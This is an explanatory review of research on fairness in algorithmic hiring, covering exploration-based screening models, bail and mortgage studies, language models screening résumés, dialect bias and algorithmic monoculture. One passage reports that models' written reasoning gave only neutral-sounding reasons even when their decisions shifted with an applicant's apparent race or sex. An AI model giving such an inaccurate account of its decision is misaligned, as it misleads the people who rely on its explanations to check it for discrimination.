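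The researchers trained two models on the 2,617 people the company had interviewed before 2018. Each model then chose from the 39,947 people who applied later, selecting as many each month as the recruiters had. The models were trained to predict whether the company would hire a person it interviewed. Two common alternatives are to predict the recruiter's decision or to count everyone without an interview as a failure. The researchers rejected both because they build the recruiters' prejudices into the target.

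One model used supervised learning, the standard method, which predicts each applicant's chance of being hired from past examples and picks the highest. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = Ê[Y | x] + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)).

Here Ê[Y | x] is the predicted chance of being hired for someone with features x, and x̄ is the average applicant. The matrix V measures how much the training data vary in each feature and grows as data accumulate, so the bonus is large for people unlike those already in the training data. Multiplying by 1.96 puts the score near the top of a 95% confidence interval, so the model explores by ranking people on an optimistic estimate of their chance of being hired.

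Suppose the model uses a single feature, whether an applicant went to a community college, and 5% of 2,500 past interviewees did. V is then 2,500 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 119. The bonus is 1.96 × 0.95/√119, or 17 percentage points, for applicants who went to one and 1 point for everyone else. A community-college applicant with a 10% predicted chance scores 27 and outranks an applicant from the other group with a 20% chance, who scores 21. With ten times as much data, the community-college bonus shrinks to 5 points and the second applicant ranks higher.

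The real model calculated the bonus from all its features together, including race and sex. A white applicant with an unusual career could also receive a large bonus, and the average bonus was only slightly larger for Black and Hispanic applicants. After every 100 applications, the researchers retrained both models on the results of the models' choices.

| | All applicants | Recruiters' choices | Standard model | Exploring model |
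|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 33% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired after interview | – | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Compared with the recruiters, the standard model more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviews, and the exploring model more than doubled it. The increase was offset mainly by a fall in the Asian share, from 57% to 43%.

### Estimating who would have been hired

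The hiring rates for the models' picks are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of those applicants. Li and colleagues first looked only at applicants the company had interviewed. They trained another model to imitate the recruiters' preferences and compared it with the standard model. When the two models disagreed, the company had hired 17–20% of the applicants the standard model preferred and 5–8% of those the imitation preferred.

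Recruiters might still have helped by rejecting hopeless applicants, who would never appear in that comparison. The researchers therefore reweighted the results to represent everyone the models chose. If recruiters interviewed one in twenty applicants of a certain kind, and a model would have chosen all twenty, each interviewed applicant counts as twenty. This produced the figures of 32% and 27%, which are valid only if the recruiters knew nothing important that was missing from the data.

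The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, so the recruiters' decisions could be compared. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. Applicants passed by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those passed by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters could not spot hidden strengths. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from either model were hired more often than those with low scores.

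These checks make it likely that both models would have found more people the company wanted to hire. They are weaker evidence of who would do the job well, because hiring depends on managers who may be prejudiced, and only 296 of the nearly 49,000 earlier applicants had performance ratings. The company also never used either model. In the study, a model could learn from choosing an applicant only if the recruiters had interviewed that person too.

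### Why the same data gave opposite results

On the first day of 2018 the two models made identical predictions and differed only in the bonus. A low prediction for an unusual applicant can mean that similar people did badly or that the company has interviewed few of them. The standard model selects few such applicants in either case, so a mistaken prediction can persist. The exploring model selects more of them, and their results show whether the prediction was right. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants it selected did not decline over the 16 months, which suggests that their results were good enough for the model to keep selecting them at that rate.

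There was also little reason to expect bias reversal here, because the comparison of strict and lenient recruiters showed no sign that recruiters acted on useful information missing from the data.

Women's prospects improved under both models. Li and colleagues do not isolate the reason, but the company had interviewed many women and hired them in proportion to their applications, so a model that favours people with a proven record had plenty of evidence about women.

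The recruiters interviewed more Black and Hispanic applicants than the standard model selected. A willingness to give up some quality for diversity is a poor defence of their choices, because the exploring model did better than they did on both. Li and colleagues conclude that the recruiters often passed over stronger candidates for weaker ones from the same group.

### Exploration as a remedy

The exploring model appeared to yield about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the standard model, though by the end of the period the two models' estimated hiring rates were essentially identical. The standard model's hiring rate fell much more, to about 10%, when the researchers imposed a quota that made its selections match the racial mix of the applicants. The quota applied to each batch of 100 applications, so the model had to choose about one Black or Hispanic person from every batch,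 however strong or weak the candidates were, whereas the exploring model could choose several from one batch and none from the next.

Discrimination law restricts treating applicants differently because of race, so an employer might worry about using a model that takes race as an input. Removing race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring model's inputs cut the Black and Hispanic share of its selections from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, and the white share fell from 33% to 23%. Because many applicants were Asian, being Asian had reduced an applicant's exploration bonus. Without that input, Asian applicants appeared more distinctive because their schools and careers were less common.

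Exploration gives a group a chance to show how well its members perform, but doesn't guarantee it a share of interviews. In one simulation, the researchers gradually raised Black applicants' chances of being hired, and the exploring model detected the change much sooner than the standard one. When they lowered a minority group's chances, the exploring model sharply reduced the number it selected. The method therefore depends on a fair target. If managers give Black candidates unfairly low interview scores, exploration will collect more of those scores, and the model will learn to avoid Black applicants.

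Li and colleagues found no report of an employer using such a method. They also warn that its benefits might shrink if many employers used it, because they would compete for the same overlooked candidates.

### When recruiters' inconsistency helps

The exploring model experiments deliberately, but Cowgill (2020) argues in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that people also experiment by accident when their decisions are inconsistent, and that a model can learn from those decisions to correct for their bias.

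In his theory a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a candidate from group 0 and one from group 1. They pass the interview with probabilities p₀ and p₁, and group 1 is stronger, so p₁ is higher. The recruiter earns r if the chosen candidate passes, but prejudice adds a payoff b for choosing group 0. Mood, weather and other accidents add a random amount η to the payoff for choosing group 1. The recruiter therefore chooses group 1 when

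rp₁ + η > rp₀ + b.

Let q be the share of occasions on which this happens, which Cowgill assumes is at most half. The company records who received an offer and counts everyone else as a failure. A model trained on these records estimates the chance of an offer as qp₁ for group 1 and (1 − q)p₀ for group 0. It always chooses the group with the higher estimate, so it chooses group 1 only if

q > p₀/(p₀ + p₁).

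The table assumes that 60% of group 1 would pass and 40% of group 0.

| Recruiters choose group 1 | Estimate for group 1 | Estimate for group 0 | Model's choice | Effect on group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 40% | Always group 0 | None |
| 30% of the time | 18% | 28% | Always group 0 | Worse off |
| 45% of the time | 27% | 22% | Always group 1 | Better off |

If recruiters are perfectly consistent in their prejudice, a model copies it exactly. If they are slightly inconsistent, the model discriminates more than they did, because it never picks group 1, whereas they occasionally did. If they are inconsistent enough, they pick group 1 often enough for the records to show that it is stronger. The bigger the difference between the groups, the less inconsistency this takes. If 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 would pass, the model chooses correctly once recruiters pick group 1 more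 than 20% of the time.

Even in the last row, the model understates group 1's advantage, estimating a ratio of about 1.2 to 1 when the true ratio is 1.5 to 1. Cowgill proves that the estimates become unbiased only if recruiters choose completely at random, so in practice a model can reduce the bias in its data but not eliminate it.

Companies that choose models by how well they fit past decisions are likely to use them in the wrong places. A model fits the records well when it copies consistent prejudice, which is easy to predict, and badly when past decisions were inconsistent, even if it could improve on them. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, says that training on experts' decisions may similarly be worse than training on those of less consistent people. He advises regulators to look for bias where human decisions are both prejudiced and consistent.

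The theory assumes that the recruiter's whims are unrelated to the candidates' ability and that interviews are reasonably fair. In the example above, if interviewers credit group 1 with fewer than two-thirds of its successes, its recorded pass rate falls below 40%, and the model will not choose it however inconsistent the recruiter is. Inconsistency was also not enough at the company that Li and colleagues studied, where recruiters varied widely in leniency but the standard model still reduced the Black and Hispanic share.

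### A model that awarded real interviews

Cowgill also ran a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on several hundred thousand earlier applications to predict who would receive an offer. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A computer randomly chose half of the 800 to automatically receive an interview, and the others went to the usual human screeners. Neither the candidates nor their interviewers knew about the experiment.

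Human screeners would have interviewed about half of the model's choices anyway. Another 30% got an interview only because of the model, and the rest withdrew. Candidates interviewed only because of the model passed 37% of the time, and Cowgill reports that they were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the screeners chose. They were also more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, wrote 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more code per day.

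Many of the gains came from people with unusual backgrounds, such as those without a referral, prior experience or a degree from an elite college. Cowgill writes that women and racial minorities also benefited, but the 2020 draft has no figures for them.

Another limitation is that the experiment shows who gains from a model's approval but not who loses from its rejection. The model could grant interviews but not deny them, so human screeners still considered applicants it scored below 10%. Those applicants would lose that chance if the company replaced its screeners completely.

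Cowgill also warns against judging a model's effect on a group by the weight it gives to that group's traits. A model that marks down inexperienced applicants will still help them if recruiters marked them down even more. Amazon's abandoned model was plainly biased when it penalised the word "women's", but by this reasoning one cannot tell from the penalty whether women would have done worse under the model than under Amazon's recruiters.

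### Recorded interviews

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested a commercial product on real job applicants. The economists, from Monash University and elsewhere, advertised programming, web design and content jobs in the United States from April 2024 and attracted 3,296 applicants. They asked most of them to record answers to five standard questions without a live interviewer.

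The platform's software and four professional recruiters then independently scored the same 1,019 interviews. The software transcribed each recording and scored only the words, using a model trained on more than 125,000 interviews that experts had rated. The recruiters used the same criteria, but they could see or hear the applicant. The researchers compared which applicants would make a shortlist of the top quarter or top tenth.

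| | All who were scored | Recruiters' top 25% | Software's top 25% | Recruiters' top 10% | Software's top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 62.9% | 48.1% | 62.9% | 42.2% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32% | 30.3% | 37.4% | 30.0% | 42.0% |

Most of the people in the second row were Black or Hispanic. On average, the software scored women 0.19 standard deviations higher than the recruiters did, and it scored underrepresented minorities 0.21 standard deviations higher.

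These figures don't show which was fairer. The recruiters' shortlists were closer to the mix of people scored, and the software's departed from it in the other direction. To test whose scores were more informative, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. An applicant whose software score was one standard deviation higher was about 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role. For the recruiters' scores, the difference was about 4 points, which fell to 1 point after the researchers controlled for the software's score.

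If employers discriminate against women and minorities, a score that favours these groups should be worse at predicting who finds a new job, so the software's better predictions count in its favour. But its scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and the statistical evidence that they predicted this better than the recruiters' scores was weak. Finding a job also doesn't show that a person does it well.

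The recruiters were inconsistent in ways the software was not. Their scores changed with the time of day, and their marks for later answers had correlations above 0.8 with their mark for the first, compared with about 0.5 for the software. It is hard to know how far the results extend beyond these four recruiters. The software had learned from other people's ratings, so some of the difference between it and the recruiters may be a difference between two sets of human raters.

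Recording the interviews also changed which applicants were scored. Of those invited to record an interview, 40% did so, compared with 68% of those offered a live online interview and 85% of those asked only to confirm their interest. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, though equally likely to confirm their interest. Telling applicants that software would score them made little further difference. An employer that adopts both recorded interviews and software scoring may therefore lose some women before the software can score them more generously.

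### Bail and mortgages

In bail hearings, US judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a model on past cases in New York and simulated its decisions in place of the judges'. They estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by 42.0% without more crime. It could do so while also reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail, but whoever set the release rule would have to choose that reduction, because replacing judges would not automatically produce it.

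The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and concluded that judges often treat irrelevant details as informative. In Cowgill's theory, a model can exploit this sort of inconsistency.

The bail result comes from a simulation based on selective labels, a problem the study partly addressed by comparing judges of different leniency, who receive cases more or less at random. The model mainly predicted failure to appear in court, which policing should distort less than it distorts the arrest records that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai criticise.

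*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) used data on actual US mortgages to compare borrowers with equivalent risk. For many of these mortgages, the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take on the risk of default and charge for it by a fixed schedule. If two borrowers fall in the same place on the schedule, the risk of default can't justify charging one of them more. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk, which cost them over $450 million a year in total across these mortgages and those insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA).

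FinTech lenders, which process applications online with algorithms, had about the same disparity in interest rates as other lenders on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their disparity was smaller on FHA mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Automation may reduce discrimination more in approvals than in interest rates. In a 2019 version of the paper, Bartlett and colleagues estimated that from 2009 to 2015, lenders rejected 740,000 to 1.3 million applications from minority borrowers because of discrimination, but they found no discrimination in FinTech lenders' approvals.

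Using a formula can remove a loan officer's prejudice from approval decisions and still produce discriminatory prices. The rate gaps were especially large in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, where an online lender can charge more without meeting anyone. The lenders compared also had different customers, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be about the effect of replacing people.

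### People who keep the final say

When staff see a model's score but make the decision themselves, the results vary between settings. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff use a risk score when deciding which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. According to research summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), the score alone would have produced a gap of 20% between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. Staff who also used their own judgement reduced the gap to 9%.

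*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, in which staff who had an algorithm's help produced smaller disparities in investigations than staff who did not. The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone, and found larger disparities by race, ethnicity, sex and social class than when staff worked with it. Replacing the staff with the algorithm would therefore have lost some of the improvement.

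In bail research described in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, judges' discretion to depart from an algorithm's recommendations widened racial disparities in detention. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a similar finding by Stevenson and Doleac on sentencing. Race helped predict when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice, and Black defendants received longer sentences.

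The review also cites evidence that some judges outperform the algorithm. When researchers gave a model additional information, it predicted these judges' decisions better, but it predicted the decisions of judges who did worse than the algorithm less well. This suggests that the better judges make good use of facts the algorithm lacks. Keeping a person in charge can therefore narrow or widen a disparity, depending on whether that person knows something useful about the case or merely has a preference.

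Staff may also follow the model. At Cowgill's company, screeners who did not know the model's choice agreed with it on 60% of the candidates who had not withdrawn. When the company told them the model's choice, agreement rose to 85%.

### When replacement narrows a gap

The studies differ in how closely they observed the replacement of people by a model.

| Setting | What researchers observed | Effect on disadvantaged groups, compared with people deciding alone |
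|---|---|---|
| Consulting, finance and data science jobs | Past applications, rescored | Fewer Black and Hispanic people with the standard model, more with exploration; more women with both |
| Software engineers | Real interviews awarded by a model at random | More women and minorities hired; amount unknown |
| Recorded interviews | A commercial product and recruiters scoring the same real applicants | Higher scores for women and minorities |
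| Bail | Past cases, rescored | Smaller racial disparity possible |
| Mortgages | Real loans | Similar or smaller gaps in interest rates; less discrimination in approvals |
| Child protection | Real decisions by staff with and without a model | Smaller disparities when staff had the model's help |

Replacing people with models reduced disparities most where people's judgements were erratic and added little useful information, and where the model predicted a later outcome instead of copying their decisions. At the company Li and colleagues studied, this was enough to help women, but Black and Hispanic applicants benefited only when the model also explored, selecting some applicants in order to learn more about groups with little data. Replacement increased disparities, or would have, where the model had too little data on a group and did not explore, or where staff had information about a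 case that the model lacked.

Li and colleagues, Cowgill, and Avery and colleagues each compared a model with one company's screeners or a few recruiters. Employers differ widely in how much they discriminate, so these studies can't show whether models usually discriminate more or less than the people they replace.

The evidence from real use also overrepresents the people whom models help. Only one experiment here let a model award interviews on its own, and that model could not refuse anyone an interview. None of these experiments tested software that rejects applicants before anyone reads their applications.

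## Language models as screeners, and the same model used by many organisations

The models in those experiments learned from past decisions or ratings of job applicants. An employer can now screen people without such records by giving a large language model a job description and a résumé and asking whether to interview the applicant. Language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developer uses example answers and people's ratings to train the model to follow instructions and avoid offensive statements.

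A language model learns from text that millions of people wrote, mostly about things other than hiring, and its developer then shapes how it answers. The employer usually has no part in either stage. The model's bias may therefore be weaker or stronger than that of the recruiters it replaces, or favour the opposite group. Researchers usually test for it as Kline and colleagues tested employers, by submitting identical applications under different names, and measure any gap in the results against a baseline of zero.

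### Identical résumés, different names

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT on applications for entry-level jobs and found differences of 1–2 percentage points in the chance of being hired. In 2025 they extended the test to five leading models, as they summarise in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025). The models scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. The résumés had randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and names that signalled race and sex. All five models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

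The score differences were small: GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more than white men, white women 0.22 more and Black men 0.30 less. But if an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants, Black women's chances would rise by 1.7 percentage points and white women's by 1.4, while Black men's would fall by 1.4. Comparing applicants only by race would have hidden most of this, because the average scores of Black and white applicants differed by less than 0.1 points.

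Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job advertisements, changing only the name within each pair. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, accepted applications with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, almost the same as the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues found among large US employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap.

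The results for sex followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models with results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no clear gap by race or sex. The evidence for a change over time is limited, because only one of the models dates from before 2024.

A small average gap can also hide a large effect on individuals. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest racial gap, gave the two applicants in a pair different answers in 3,643 cases (15%). Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points.

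### Realistic detail brings the bias back

An employer worried about such gaps might tell the model not to discriminate, which works in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models IT workers' résumés under names that signalled race and sex. When they added one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles, the gaps in interview rates almost disappeared.

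The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 percentage points to 11, even with the instructions against bias still in place. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6–9 points. Across all the tests, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

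Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but deleting them left the gaps about the same size. When the prompt included Meta's details, asking the models to reason in writing before deciding removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer therefore can't assume a prompt that passed one test will remain fair after someone edits it.

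The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. The researchers searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex. Even in these cases, the model gave only neutral-sounding reasons.

Removing names would not have solved the problem either. When the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni network, the models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges. These tests were more realistic than earlier ones, but they typically left out the detailed job descriptions that real screening would include.

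### Dialect

A model that favours Black names may still penalise other signs that a person is Black. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve versions of five language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4. The researchers showed the models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a text was the only evidence, they convicted these speakers 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. When the defendant had already been found guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English.

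When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 suggested that training on human feedback had improved what the model wrote about African Americans but not its judgements of their dialect. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common datasets for this training contained no examples teaching models to treat the two dialects equally.

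Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during post-training, often give text in the dialect lower scores. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that testing a model on one text at a time may understate its bias. Further training reduced the bias for some traits when a model judged each tweet alone, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared two tweets. When a recruiter asks a model to choose between two cover letters, the task is closer to comparing two tweets than to judging one alone.

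### Why the tests disagree

An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. One team asked the model for a score and the other for a yes or no. They also used different résumés and prompts, and possibly different versions of the model. We cannot tell from these two studies which difference mattered, but other research has varied some of these factors.

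A model's bias can depend on the task it is given. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions covering two sexes and six ethnic groups. When asked to estimate salaries, all five models gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. A model could therefore favour women for interviews and still suggest paying them less. Racial differences in the estimates were less consistent.

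The result also depends on which gender cue is tested. In the salary experiment, the male and female versions also differed in wording, such as "technical lead" in one and "people manager" in the other. In a smaller test, Keita and colleagues separated the wording from the name, title and pronouns. They tested each of four models as both an ordinary recruiter and a senior human resources expert. The male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but the male name, title and pronouns clearly did so in only four.

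Some screening software ranks résumés by how closely they match a job description, as a search engine ranks pages. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) tested models used this way. According to HR Dive, the models preferred white names in 85% of cases and women's names in 11%, and they never ranked Black men's names above white men's. Results can also vary by industry. In *JobFair*, Wang and Wu (2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and that the bias was strongest in health care.

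Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training explains why later models favour Black names. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) partly tested this in *Monocultural Biases* by comparing ten open models, all released in 2025 or later, before and after post-training. The models chose between two applicants for the same job while the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date. Post-training moved the models towards Black applicants by 1 to 2 percentage points on average, but almost all of this came from two models that had strongly favoured white applicants. Post-training can therefore remove a racial bias, but it does not explain the preference for Black names in general. This preference also differs from bias reversal, which comes from selective labels.

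Post-training worsened age bias in eight of the ten models, and on average made them 3.6 points less likely to choose an older applicant. For one model, Bone and colleagues could trace the change to training on example answers, which was also the stage that most improved its judgement of applicants' qualifications.

| Study | What the model had to do | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Score one résumé | Most models marked down Black men | Favoured women |
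| Gao and colleagues | Answer yes or no | Oldest model favoured white names; later ones favoured Black names or neither | Oldest model favoured men; most later ones favoured women |
| Karvonen and Marks | Answer yes or no, with company details | Favoured Black applicants | Favoured women |
| Retrieval study reported by HR Dive | Rank résumés by match with the job | Favoured white names | Favoured men |
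| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Inconsistent | Higher estimates for men |
| Bone and colleagues | Choose one of two applicants | Mostly favoured Black applicants | Mostly favoured women |

An employer can't infer from these studies how its own screener will behave, so it would have to test the model, prompt and task it uses.

### One model at ten employers

Kline and colleagues found that discrimination varied widely between employers, so an applicant turned away by one had a better chance at another. That chance shrinks if both employers use the same software. Researchers call this shared use algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that all grow the same crop and are vulnerable to the same disease. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

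Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use one model with the same prompt and threshold, all ten reject the same 20% of qualified applicants.

Employers that use different models may fall somewhere in between. Suppose one qualified applicant in ten has an unusual career, and each model independently rejects 90% of these applicants and about 12% of the rest. Every model still rejects 20% overall.

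| | Wrongful refusals per person, on average | Refused by all ten | Refused by none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 2 | 0.00001% | 11% |
| Different models, similar mistakes | 2 | 3.5% | 24% |
| One shared model | 2 | 20% | 80% |

The number of mistakes is the same in each row, so testing each employer's accuracy separately would not reveal the difference. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose a measure that does. For k employers, it is

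H = P(all k refuse the same person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ),

where f₁ is the first employer's refusal rate, and so on. Independent decisions give a value of 1. Two employers that share the model in the example would have a value of 0.2/(0.2 × 0.2), or 5.

They used this measure to test whether models that share training data fail the same people. On credit and census data, models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although their error rates were nearly identical. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a comparison of groups could miss it. Building models on a shared general-purpose model had mixed results. For images, it produced fewer shared failures than training each model from scratch.

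### How similar real models are

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so an employer that buys the best model may make mistakes more like those of other employers.

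The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions and used the ratings to simulate a market. In the simulation, each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants the model rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of this exclusion may be justified, since some résumés are a poor fit for the job.

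In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, an applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the competitor. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more often for reasons other than race, sex or age, probably because they had become better at judging qualifications. But older applicants were excluded more often, at an average rate of 20.1%, compared with 14.5% for younger ones.

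*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* provides evidence from real hiring, though not from language models reading résumés. It analyses 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, scored applicants on how they played online games. It trained models to recognise people who played like an employer's current staff, and 42 of these models served more than one company. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would predict. People would have to apply to 25 positions to reduce their risk of being rejected by all of them to below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

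By contrast, rejections in Kline and colleagues' experiment followed almost exactly the pattern that independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect because their fictitious applicants all had plausible qualifications for entry-level jobs, which gave employers less reason to agree on whom to reject. The pymetrics study also did not test whether the games predict job performance, so some of the people it counts as rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable.

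The same records show how pooling a vendor's results can hide racial disparities. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators generally look for a ratio below 0.8. When Bommasani, Bana and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.6% of them fell below that level for Black applicants by more than chance could explain. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

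### More people shut out, or different people?

A shared model does not necessarily put more people out of work. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that firms with vacancies still have to fill them. If they share a ranking, one firm hires the top candidate, the next hires the second, and so on. About as many people should end up without jobs as when firms rank candidates differently, but they will probably be different people. This would be especially worrying if more of them came from one race or sex. The results for older applicants suggest that the same worry applies to age.

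Some applicants may even gain when firms share a model. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm had one vacancy and kept making offers until someone accepted. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because those it ranked highest could choose among several offers. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find a job when firms shared a model, but seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

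Firms can be worse off sharing a model, even one that is more accurate than their own recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that hire one person each, in random order, taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the same ranking, the firm that hires second gets its second choice. If the second firm had its own ranking, it would often get its first choice, and its independent opinion could correct the other firm's mistake.

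They prove that this can leave both firms worse off under two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either ranking must be better on average than the second choice in that ranking. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose to use, even though they would hire better people in total without it.

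Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (The calculation uses the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm.)

| | Average value of firm 1's hire | Average value of firm 2's hire |
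|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.4 |
| Both use the algorithm | 61.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and, in this example, end up with very slightly worse hires than before. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in its own model of a hiring market, and also concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Neither result measures who gets hired, so one group could lose a lot even if the overall loss is small.

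### One model to test and correct

The best argument for a shared model is that people can test it once and correct it for everyone. Researchers studying pymetrics could run every applicant through every model, which nobody could do with hundreds of recruiters. They found that every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. Likewise, replacing the target in the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would change the scores at every hospital that used it.

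Karvonen and Marks developed a correction for language models that works better than instructions. As a model reads a résumé, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, associated with race. They did the same for sex. For each direction, they then replaced every activation v with

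v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 1 and 3, the correction would move every applicant to 2, so that the model could no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

The correction reduced most gaps to below 1 percentage point and all of them to below 2.5. It also worked when a college was the only clue to race, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. Two of the four models lost less than half a point on a test of general knowledge, and the others lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

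This correction requires access to the model's activations. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet can usually change only the prompt, so it depends on the developer to make the correction. The employer also cannot see whether other employers are rejecting the same people. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators to run standard tests that measure how closely different firms' biases match.
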